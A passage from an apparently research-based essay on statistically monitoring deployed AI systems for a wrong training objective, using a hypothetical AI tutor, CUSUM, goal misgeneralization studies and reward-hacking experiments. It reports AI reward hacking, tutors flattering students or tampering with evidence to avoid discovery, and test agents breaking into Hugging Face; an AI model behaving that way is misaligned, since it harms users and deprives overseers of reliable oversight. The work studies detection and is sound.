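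The threshold determines how the company trades false alarms against delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 500 measurements that fluctuate around zero, followed by a shift too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 more measurements. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted much sooner but also raised a false alarm at measurement 112.

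### How many exam results does the company need?

In 1971 Lorden proved a limit on how good this trade-off can be. Let A be the average number of results between false alarms, and let K be the KL divergence of the new distribution of outcomes from the old one. For a pass rate that falls from p to q,

K = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

When false alarms are very rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

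ln(A) / K,

and CUSUM comes close to this limit. K is the amount by which W rises per result after the change, and a threshold of ln(A) guarantees at least A results between false alarms, so the formula is roughly the height of the threshold divided by the speed of the climb.

Suppose the company will accept one false alarm in ten years. That is one in 520,000 results, and ln(520,000) is about 13.2. For a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 78 percent, K is 0.00122, so the company needs about 13.2/0.00122, or 10,800, results, which takes 11 weeks to collect. The first relevant result arrives only after 26 weeks, so detection takes 37 weeks in all. By then 37,000 students have started with the worse tutor, and about 740 who would otherwise have passed have failed or will fail.

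K shrinks with the square of the drop, so detecting a drop a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many results. Detecting a drop to 79.5 percent takes about 170,000 results, or more than three years' worth.

These figures are too pessimistic for a company that sets its threshold carefully. The guarantee behind b = ln(A) greatly understates the time between false alarms when changes are small. With b at 13.2, the company would have a false alarm about once in 8,000 years. In a closer approximation for CUSUM, the average interval between false alarms is (e^b − b − 1)/K and the delay is (b − 1 + e^(−b))/K. To get one false alarm in ten years, the company can lower b to about 6.5, and it would then need about 4,500 results to detect the change. The table compares the two thresholds. Extra failures include students who have started with the tutor but not yet sat the exam.

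| New pass rate | Results needed, cautious threshold | Extra failures | Results needed, adjusted threshold | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,800 | 1,390 | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| 78% | 10,800 | 740 | 4,500 | 610 |
| 79% | 42,600 | 690 | 13,400 | 390 |
| 79.5% | 170,000 | 980 | 36,500 | 310 |

A five-point fall takes only a week or two of results to detect, so nearly all the harm occurs during the 26 weeks before the first result. Tolerating one false alarm a year instead of one in ten years would let the company detect the two-point fall only about two weeks sooner. A surrogate that shortened that 26-week wait would save far more time, if the company could trust it.

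The calculation is also optimistic in some ways. It assumes that results arrive steadily, but many real exams take place once a year. If the only exam is in March, a fault that begins in April can't affect the results for eleven months. The calculation also assumes that the company knows how large the fall will be, so each row of the table describes a CUSUM designed for a different fall. A CUSUM designed for a fall from 80 percent to 78 is poor at detecting a fall to 79.5, because 79.5 is closer to 80 than to 78 and W still drifts downwards.

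The same formula applies when an expected improvement doesn't appear. If higher ratings led the company to expect a pass rate of 82 percent but the rate stays at 80, the company can use 82 as the old rate. It would then need about 10,000 results with the cautious threshold, slightly fewer than for the fall from 80 to 78.

### Tests that don't assume the size of the change

With a confidence sequence, the company doesn't have to guess the size of the fall. An ordinary confidence interval is reliable at one sample size, chosen in advance. A 95 percent confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new result, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. The company can therefore check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

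One way to build such a sequence uses betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each student's result, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 20 percent. If the rate is 20 percent, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence against the 20 percent figure. Repeating the game for every possible failure rate, and ruling out those for which the gambler reaches $20, leaves a range of plausible rates that narrows as results come in.

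Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into an alarm in three steps.

1. Estimate the system's error rate before deployment, and take the upper end of the plausible range.
2. After deployment, update a lower bound on the error rate as each outcome arrives.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper end of the old range by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The tolerance lets the company ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. They set the tolerance at a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits within the frame consistently set off the alarm, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised alarms over distortions that did little harm.

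The method makes almost no assumptions about how the data change, but it needs a good baseline. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, the margin on the old error rate was about 2.5 percentage points. For the tutor, a margin that large would hide a two-point fall in the pass rate, however many new results came in. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that larger increases in error produce shorter detection delays.

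When conditions may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since deployment, which is slow to reflect a late decline. If the tutor works well for a year and the pass rate then drops to 78 percent, the average after 11 more weeks of results is still 79.65 percent. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes a solution, also from Lorden, which is to start a new test with every new result and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. Some of the tests will have started close to the change. However, this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. A single test with a 5 percent error rate has a 95 percent chance of never raising a false alarm, but a detector that keeps starting new tests will eventually raise one, and the theory guarantees only that false alarms are rare on average.

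### Monitoring with few outcomes, or none

These tests all require data on outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that in medicine these data are often late, expensive or unavailable. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose accuracy declined. A detector that received outcomes immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began, one that received them a week late raised an alarm several steps later, and one that received them a month late never did. The simulation covered only about five weeks, so a month's delay left hardly any time for an alarm. The results show that even a short delay can seriously impair detection when a system deteriorates quickly, but they don't show that delayed monitoring always fails.

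Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to do without outcomes after deployment. They trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from each input. Then they used old cases with known outcomes to find a level of predicted error that separated the first model's good predictions from its bad ones fairly well. After deployment, they tracked the share of cases above that level and raised an alarm when it rose. The second model could be quite inaccurate, since it only had to rank cases roughly by error.

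On four datasets with artificial changes, this method caught 83 percent of the changes that the same test identified when it had the true errors, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Simply using the predicted errors in place of the true ones caught 67 percent, and 41 percent of the alarms were false. Real changes were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict income in each American state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. Their method caught 48 percent of the harmful changes, with very few false alarms.

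The guarantee on false alarms holds if the share of cases that the second model wrongly flags doesn't rise after deployment. There is no such guarantee for missed changes, which is a serious gap for the tutor company. A model that predicts exam failure from students' characteristics can detect an intake of weaker students but not worse teaching. If a retrained tutor flatters the same kinds of students as before, the model will predict the same number of failures as last year.

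A compromise is to collect a few real outcomes and predict the rest. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had one case with a real outcome and 15 without at each step. They used another model to predict the missing outcomes, measured its error on the cases with real outcomes, and subtracted that error from the overall estimate. This correction removes any consistent bias in the predictions, and more accurate predictions make the estimate more precise.

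The researchers tested the method on a small language model that answered questions. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the real outcomes alone. With GPT-4.1 making the guesses, it came at about step 450. These gains are modest. The researchers also set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 25 percent, which is higher than many companies would accept. The method still needs real outcomes from the current period, so the tutor company could examine fewer students but would have to wait just as long for the first exam result.

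### Slow declines, many measures and small groups

A wrong objective may cause harm gradually, as the system learns more ways to exploit it during training. Suppose the pass rate falls by a tenth of a point a week for 20 weeks instead of two points at once. For the first ten weeks, the pass rate is still closer to 80 percent than to 78, so W keeps returning to zero. With the cautious threshold, the alarm takes roughly twice as long as it would after a sudden fall, although fewer students are harmed in the early weeks.

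A tutor trained on the wrong objective from the beginning is even harder to detect, because changepoint detection looks for a move from good to bad and this tutor has no good period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with chatbots whose reasoning got worse as a conversation grew longer. The decline began at the first turn, so the streams meant to define normal behaviour already contained it. In one replay of these streams, no detector caught more than 6.7 percent of the later changes. The tutor company would need a baseline from another source, such as the old tutor or a holdout.

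Tracking more measures brings more false alarms, but controlling them adds little delay. If the company tracks 100 unrelated measures and each gives a false alarm once every ten years, it will get one about every five weeks. To return to one every ten years overall, it has to limit each measure to one every 1,000 years. Because the formula uses the logarithm of A, this raises the number of results needed to detect the two-point fall from 10,800 to about 14,600, which adds less than four weeks.

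Small groups are a stronger reason to keep many measures. Suppose 1 student in 20 has dyslexia, and a new tutor lowers this group's pass rate from 80 to 70 percent without affecting anyone else. The overall rate falls by only half a percentage point, and the cautious detector takes more than three years to detect the drop. If the company instead tracks 20 groups separately, each with 50 students a week, and still allows only one false alarm in ten years across all of them, it needs about 470 results from the affected group to detect the drop, which takes a little over nine weeks.

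Li found the same effect in tests with artificial declines that affected a single topic. When the topics were pooled, the monitor never detected a mild decline, however many answers an expensive judge model graded. When each topic was tested separately, the monitor detected the decline with the same number of graded answers. But the company has to divide its students in a useful way before it knows which ones are doing worse. It also needs enough students in each group. Detecting the same ten-point fall in a group with 10 students a week would take nearly a year of results.

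### When waiting is affordable

These delays are acceptable if the system can't do much harm in the meantime. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when its circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

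He gives the condition a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value, k the number of decisions the system makes before training can respond, and T the number it makes altogether. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks the longer the system is in use. Christiano concedes that existing proofs of such bounds cover models simpler than neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

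A long horizon increases k in this formula. If teaching one student counts as one decision and the company retrains every night on reliable feedback, k is about 140. If the company has to wait for exam results to get reliable feedback, k is at least 26,000, or 182 times as large. To bring the average shortfall back to the same level, T would have to grow by a factor of 182 squared, about 33,000. The formula only describes how the limit scales, but it shows that a tutor can be low-stakes with fast feedback and much less so with slow feedback, even though each session matters just as much.

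Christiano notes that the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, so training would have to rely on the best judgement available at the time rather than wait for outcomes. He wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he argues that even low-stakes situations can be dangerous. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things may get worse through thousands of small changes, none large enough to provoke a response.

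Outcome monitoring faces its hardest test when each use of a system does little harm and the effects appear late. An AI tutor that makes students slightly more dependent on hints does almost no harm in any one session. If the harm appears in exam results after six months, the company has a reasonable chance of catching it. If it appears ten years later, when former students struggle at work, everyone the tutor has taught in the meantime has been exposed. By then, schools may have dismissed the teachers they would need to replace the tutor.

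Retraining also doesn't undo the harm to people the system has already affected. Of the 740 extra failures in the example, about 520 are students who haven't yet sat the exam when the alarm sounds, and the company might still help them with extra lessons. The other 220 have already failed, and some may have lost a university place. Because 740 is small compared with the 520,000 students who use the tutor over ten years, the company could reasonably call the situation low-stakes on average, though a student who lost a place could reasonably disagree. The patients who died in CAST are a more extreme case, since withdrawing a drug protects only later patients.

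### Results about a retired model

The company may have already replaced the version of the tutor that caused the alarm by the time it sounds. OpenAI reported that it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the year after the model's launch in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, the tutor company would release two or three new versions before it saw the first exam result from the current one.

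Each version would also teach only about 10,000 students, slightly fewer than the 10,800 the cautious detector needs to detect a two-point fall. With the adjusted threshold, the company could detect a fault confined to one version, but the alarm would come about 20 weeks after it had retired that version. With nightly updates, a single version would teach fewer than 150 students, far too few to judge it by.

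This is less damaging to the original hypothesis than it seems, because the hypothesis is about the objective and not any one version. If the company trains every version on star ratings, a fault in the ratings should affect all of them, and the company can combine their results. Late evidence about a retired tutor would still be a good reason to change the objective. But companies change objectives too. OpenAI regularly tries new reward signals, including the one in the update it withdrew. A company that does this often may never use one objective long enough to collect the results it needs.

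A new version of the tutor can also make the detector less reliable. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set CUSUM thresholds using one language model and applied them unchanged to two others. Within 33 turns, the detector caught 6 of 18 declining conversations with one of the new models and 1 of 18 with the other. The conversations were short and the samples small, but the results suggest that the tutor company can't assume last year's thresholds will work for this year's tutor. Recalibrating them would add to the delay because it would require more exam results.

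### Harm that comes first

Some harm is over before long-run monitoring can begin. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted days, so outcomes measured after six months, or even one week, would have come too late to serve as a warning.

The agents were in a test, not in public use. The incident alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained them on a wrong objective, but it does show that AI systems can now break the low-stakes condition, since a short run of decisions seriously harmed an outside company before anyone could retrain the system. A developer has to guard against this kind of harm by restricting what a system can do and monitoring its actions as they happen.

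## Telling a wrong objective from other causes

When the pass rate falls, the tutor company doesn't yet know why. Star ratings may be a bad objective for a tutor, the exam may have become harder, or storms may have closed schools for three weeks. If the company gets the cause wrong, it may replace a working objective or go on training a tutor that teaches badly.

### Rival explanations

A wrong objective has at least five rivals.

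- **Distribution shift:** weaker students may have enrolled. The tutor may itself have caused this, for example by putting off stronger ones.
- **Lack of capability:** the tutor can't teach the subject well enough, whatever its developers reward.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the reward was right, but the tutor learned a different goal, which shows only in new situations.
- **A changed outcome measure:** the examiners may have set harder questions or raised the pass mark.
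- **Outside events:** schools may have closed, or lost their mathematics teachers.

Suppose the company keeps a random holdout on the old tutor. The table gives the pattern that each cause would usually produce.

| Cause | Star ratings | Pass rate with the new tutor | Pass rate in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Rise | Falls, or rises less than expected | Steady |
| Distribution shift (weaker students) | Steady or lower | Falls | Falls |
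| Lack of capability | Low or flat | Low or flat | Steady |
| Goal misgeneralization | High in familiar situations, often lower in new ones | Falls in new situations | Steady, unless the old tutor learned the same goal |
| Changed outcome measure (harder exam) | Steady | Falls | Falls by about as much |
| Outside event (school closures) | Could go either way | Falls | Falls by about as much |

Weaker students, a harder exam and school closures all lower the pass rate in both groups, so the comparison with the holdout shows that the new tutor isn't the main cause, but not which of these three is responsible. The company could check whether the exam was harder by giving some of last year's questions to a sample of this year's students.

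An incapable tutor can also look like one with a wrong objective. If students can't judge an explanation, a friendly tutor that explains badly will earn high ratings and produce poor results. A tutor that has learned the wrong goal may also keep earning high ratings in new situations, in which case you can't detect the problem from its ratings.

Comparing against the holdout can also miss the fault the company is looking for. If the company trained the old tutor on stars too, both tutors may teach badly, and the comparison will show only the harm from the extra training. A holdout with no AI tutor would avoid this problem, but the comparison would then measure the effect of having an AI tutor at all.

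### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is probably the easiest of the five to mistake for a wrong objective, because in both cases a capable system does something its designers didn't want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

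The reward was correct throughout. But in training, running to the right earned exactly the same points as going for the coin, so the reward did not determine which of the two the agent learned. Something similar could happen to a tutor trained on exam passes instead of stars. If every student who finished the workbook also passed, the tutor might learn to hurry students through it. The fault would appear when a new syllabus made the workbook less useful.

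Langosco and colleagues distinguished pursuit of the wrong goal from a lack of capability by counting the two kinds of failure separately. If the agent died or got stuck, they counted it as a failure of capability. If it missed the coin but reached the end of the level, it had kept its skills and used them for the wrong goal. They also considered whether the agent was heading for the tall wall beside the coin, but further experiments favoured the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right.

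The remedy was to vary the training levels rather than correct the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This suggests that the tutor company could test its reward by keeping it the same, varying the students and exams used in training, and seeing whether the fault goes away. If it does, the reward was probably sound. If it doesn't, the reward may be wrong, or the training may still not be varied enough. In a maze version of the experiment, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese, and it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers had spread it over quite a large area.

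Outcomes can make such an agent look partly successful. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way still got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels with randomly placed coins, even though it was not looking for them. A baseline agent got 55.50 percent, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental successes, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. A success rate of 59 percent is hard to interpret without such a figure, and the tutor company would similarly need to know how many students pass without the tutor.

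### Monitoring the training score

Developers often stop calculating the training score once a system is in use. In an online discussion of learned goals, one commenter suggested continuing to calculate it and watching the running total as an easy way to detect such goals. This works well for objectives that accumulate, such as points in a game or stars after each session. It is less useful for an objective that is scored only once, at the end, such as whether a car ever crashed.

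If a system has learned a goal that differs from the specified one, its score should fall when pursuing the learned goal no longer achieves the specified one. In CoinRun, the average points per level would have dropped as soon as the coins moved, and nobody would have had to guess what the agent was pursuing. According to the commenter, a bad score is a useful warning, though a good score so far doesn't guarantee a good one later.

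However, the method doesn't reveal a wrong objective, because the running total measures success at the objective the developers specified. The CoastRunners boat would have passed this check, and so would a tutor that has learned to flatter students.

The running total of stars is still useful when read alongside the pass rate. If both fall, the likely causes are a learned goal, a lack of capability or a change in the students. If stars rise while passes fall, a wrong objective becomes more likely, though a harder exam would explain the falling passes equally well. The company should also check the holdout's ratings, because new students may rate more harshly, which would lower the stars for both tutors.

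### What a holdout can separate

Some simple algebra shows how much of the problem a holdout solves. Let T be the average outcome, here the pass rate, and let it depend on both the policy and the environment, which includes the students, the exam and everything else outside the tutor. The company used policy π₀ in last year's environment e₀ and uses policy π₁ in this year's environment e₁. The total change is T(π₁, e₁) − T(π₀, e₀). Adding and subtracting T(π₀, e₁), the result the old tutor would get this year, gives

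total change = [T(π₀, e₁) − T(π₀, e₀)] + [T(π₁, e₁) − T(π₀, e₁)].

The left bracket is the change in the old tutor's results between the two environments, and the right bracket is the new tutor's effect in the new environment. If every student had moved to the new tutor, nobody could observe T(π₀, e₁), but the holdout provides a direct estimate of it.

Suppose the pass rate was 80 percent last year and is 75 percent this year with the new tutor, while the holdout's rate is 77 percent. The environment accounts for 3 of the lost points and the new tutor for 2. If higher ratings led the company to expect the new tutor to add 4 points, it has a shortfall of 6 points to explain.

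The new tutor's effect may depend on the environment. If it drilled students in the kinds of question on last year's exam, it might have raised last year's pass rate to 83 percent, even though it lowers this year's. The company could then equally say that the new tutor added 3 points and the change of environment removed 8, which gives the same total loss of 5 points. The holdout can provide figures only for the account in which the tutor did harm, because nobody ran the new tutor last year.

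### Splitting the environment's share

The 3 points lost to the environment could come from weaker students, a harder exam or both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to split this kind of loss, for models that make predictions, into the part due to a change in the cases a model is given and the part due to a change in how those cases turn out. In the tutor example, the first change would be more students arriving badly prepared, and the second would be students with the same preparation passing less often.

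The second kind of change is measurable only for students who appear in both years. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population, in which each type of student x has a weight proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are that type's shares in the old and new populations. Types that are rare in either year get little weight. The calculation goes from the old population to the shared one, changes the pass rates, and then goes on to the new population.

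Suppose 75 percent of last year's students were well prepared, and 90 percent of them passed, compared with 50 percent of the rest. In this year's holdout, 70 percent are well prepared, and the pass rates are 89 percent for them and 49 percent for the rest. About 73 percent of the shared population is then well prepared.

| Step | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old population to shared population | 80.0% | 79.1% | −0.9 |
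| Old pass rates to new pass rates | 79.1% | 78.1% | −1.0 |
| Shared population to new population | 78.1% | 77.0% | −1.1 |

About 2 of the 3 points come from the weaker intake, and 1 comes from lower pass rates among students with similar preparation. Those lower pass rates might reflect a harder exam or school closures.

It might also reflect something about the students that the company didn't record. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, then used it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61 percent instead of 70. They had deliberately left out education, and their method attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. But people in Maryland tend to have more education, and when the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland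 rose to 70 percent. The apparent change in that relationship was partly due to the difference in education between the two states.

The diagnosis can still save money by avoiding unnecessary data collection. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed the model's poor performance in the general population to unfamiliar cases. Data from all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When young people were merely overrepresented, giving more weight to the existing data on older people raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

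These divisions are partly a matter of convention. Cai and colleagues note that the split between the two population steps can be somewhat arbitrary. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which presents another attribution method, notes that the two kinds of change can compound each other. Neither method tests the objective, because an objective that was bad in both years would produce no change to attribute.

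### Isolating the objective

The holdout attributes a loss of 2 points to the new tutor, but a wrong objective is only one possible reason. The new tutor may have a software fault, or it may have learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. To isolate the objective, the company needs a third tutor, π₂, trained from the same starting model, on the same students and for as long, but with a corrected objective. It might use surprise tests a week after each session in place of stars. If the company assigns students to all three tutors at random, it can split the new tutor's effect again:

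T(π₁, e₁) − T(π₀, e₁) = [T(π₂, e₁) − T(π₀, e₁)] + [T(π₁, e₁) − T(π₂, e₁)].

Suppose 79 percent of students with the corrected tutor pass. Retraining with the corrected objective would then have raised the pass rate by 2 points, and using stars instead would have lowered it by 4 points relative to the corrected tutor. The comparison with the old tutor showed only half of that loss, because it left out the gain that the same training could have produced. If the corrected tutor's pass rate were also 75 percent, the company would have no evidence against using stars as the objective, though the corrected objective might have the same defect.

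The company must train both tutors to the same extent. Gao and colleagues' curves show that the true reward depends on how far optimisation has gone. If the company stopped training the corrected tutor early, that tutor might do better simply because training had changed it less.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) used this design with language models in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained one copy of each model on a true reward and another on a misspecified one. In the coding task, for example, the true reward required a program to pass all ten tests, while the misspecified reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed at least one. On average across three tasks and three models, 87 percent of outputs from the copies trained on misspecified rewards met the definition of reward hacking, compared with 5 percent from the copies trained on true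 rewards.

Comparing the misspecified copies with the control copies avoids attributing too many hacks to the reward. With one of the models, 67 percent of the programs written by the misspecified copy counted as hacks, but so did 15 percent of those written by the control, since a program can fail a test through ordinary incompetence. The misspecified reward therefore accounts for (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67, or about 78 percent, of the misspecified copy's hacks.

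Yan and Hewitt wrote both rewards, so they knew which was correct. A company that knew the correct objective would normally be using it already. It can still make the comparison if the better objective is too expensive for routine training, or if it suspects one component of its objective and can train a version without that component. For example, OpenAI could have trained a version of its April 2025 update without the thumbs-up signal, though the faults it described may have come from several changes acting together.

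The comparison also needs many students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company would need about 7,000 exam results for each tutor. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about 1,700. Because training involves chance, two tutors trained on the same objective may turn out differently, so the company should train several on each objective (Yan and Hewitt trained three).

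### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Studying the tutor's sessions to work out what it is pursuing might not spare a company this expense, because several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows this for data from experts' demonstrations and from comparisons between courses of action.

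Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so nobody needs to know which version a system learned. The ambiguity does matter if, for example, a tutor keeps setting easy problems and may have learned to seek stars, correct answers or short sessions. If easy problems produce all three, more records of the same kind won't show which one it learned to seek. The company would learn more from a situation where the three goals require different actions.

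Langosco and colleagues created such a situation in another maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, excluding trials in which the line was in the way. Training had never required it to distinguish colour from shape. The result alone does not show that anything went wrong, because that depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

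Unlike an outside observer, the tutor company knows what reward it specified, because it wrote the reward. It has to infer only what the tutor learned, and then decide whether the specified reward was what it wanted. The holdout and the corrected tutor help with that decision even if it remains unclear what the tutor learned.

### A successful diagnosis

Researchers have traced a harmful result to the objective of at least one widely used system. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The software turns a year of insurance claims into a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and doctors considered others above the 55th. The hospitals wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs,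 but the developers had trained the software to predict the following year's medical costs.

The researchers had the inputs, scores, objective and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The costs in the table show that the software did well at its objective.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
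| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients near the automatic threshold had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. This happened because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers discuss barriers to care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system as possible causes of the spending gap. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. Someone who tracked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong, even after comparing the two groups.

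Obermeyer and colleagues could also rule out several other explanations. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it didn't lack capability. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so the disparity didn't depend on using the count of illnesses to measure health. The researchers checked whether the extra care had changed the health of the people who received it, and ruled out a large effect. Doctors weren't the source of the disparity either, since the programme was 19.2 percent Black and choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3 percent Black.

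They then trained new models in the same way and on the same patients, but with different objectives. One model predicted total costs and another predicted active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group chosen by the cost model and 26.7 percent of the group chosen by the health model. The tutor company needs this kind of comparison, in which only the objective changes.

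The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

These results show that the choice of label caused most of the disparity, but not that the number of chronic conditions is the right label. The health model was worse at finding expensive patients, and cutting costs was one of the programme's aims. Someone who cared only about costs could look at the same figures and keep the original objective.

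The researchers also had an easier problem than the tutor company. Their software predicted what would happen to patients, so they could train a new model and apply it to old records without waiting. A tutor changes what its students learn, so the company can't tell from last year's records how the same students would have done with a different tutor. It has to run a new experiment and wait another six months.

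### More code, but few more releases

The cause of a gap between activity and results can also remain unclear after careful study. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30 percent.

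These two figures cover slightly different sets of tools. The 180 percent rise in commits includes work by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases, so the researchers didn't estimate the agents' effect on releases. Without the agents, the rise is about 140 percent. The gap is still large, and it appears with each of the other two kinds of tool. In the table, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main version of a program.

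| Increase after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents that write code alongside a developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

Coding agents could be seen as having the wrong objective. Their developers may reward code that passes tests or pleases a reviewer, while users want software worth having. An agent trained that way might produce a lot of code but little of value. Evidence from app stores seems to fit this explanation. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the new apps' total use in their first three months didn't increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

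Demirer and colleagues favour a different explanation for the gap in releases. People still have to review code, merge it and decide when to publish, and AI has sped up these steps less than the writing. If reviewers are already busy, better code-writing tools can't raise releases much, even if the code is excellent. Their model fits the autocomplete results when AI output is a poor substitute for human work at each stage. They say the flat use of new apps could be due to poor quality or users' limited attention, and that their data can't distinguish between the two. It may also be too early to tell, since people take time to discover new apps.

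Other causes could explain these measurements. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, which would raise the line count but not the number of releases. The researchers could measure a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published some before. Among adopters of Claude Code, one of the agents, that left 2,800 of the 17,346 developers in the commit analysis, so the two columns cover different groups. Because the comparison developers come from the previous year, the estimates also include anything else that changed between the two years. This design is reasonable, since many developers in the same year may have been using AI privately.

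To check for such errors, Demirer and colleagues applied the method to two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, raised them by 23 percent. These tools also showed some of the same weakening between early and late stages. Neither has a training objective, so a gap of this kind can arise without a wrong objective.

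The study wasn't designed to test how the agents were trained, and its results fit either a bad objective or a good objective with too few reviewers. Two experiments could help separate these explanations. A company could give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams, and if their releases caught up with their commits, reviewing had been the bottleneck. It could also train two agents equally hard, one to pass tests and the other to write code that experienced maintainers still want months later, and assign them to teams at random. If the second agent's code led to more releases and more use with the same number of reviewers, that would be evidence against the first agent's objective.

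## When the system influences what is measured

The tutor company relies on exam results because the tutor doesn't mark the exams. But a tutor that spends six months with a student can influence what exams and surveys record. It can change the student, including what the student wants from a lesson, and it can hide or alter the evidence that reaches the company. If the company removes every tutor it catches doing this, the remaining tutors may be honest, or may tamper only in ways the company never discovers. Even a very simple system can change people, but altering evidence takes more capability, and avoiding discovery for months takes the most.

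### Predictions that bring about their own results

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The resulting change in outcomes can look like ordinary distribution shift, even though the model caused it.

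Suppose the tutor company forecasts whether each student will pass, and the tutor gives harder work to students with good forecasts and easier work to the rest. Half the students are well prepared. Without forecasts, 60 percent of the well-prepared students would pass, compared with 40 percent of the others. Suppose also that each percentage point a forecast is above 50 percent raises the student's true chance of passing by 0.3 points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. Perdomo and colleagues describe an example of the same form with a biased coin.

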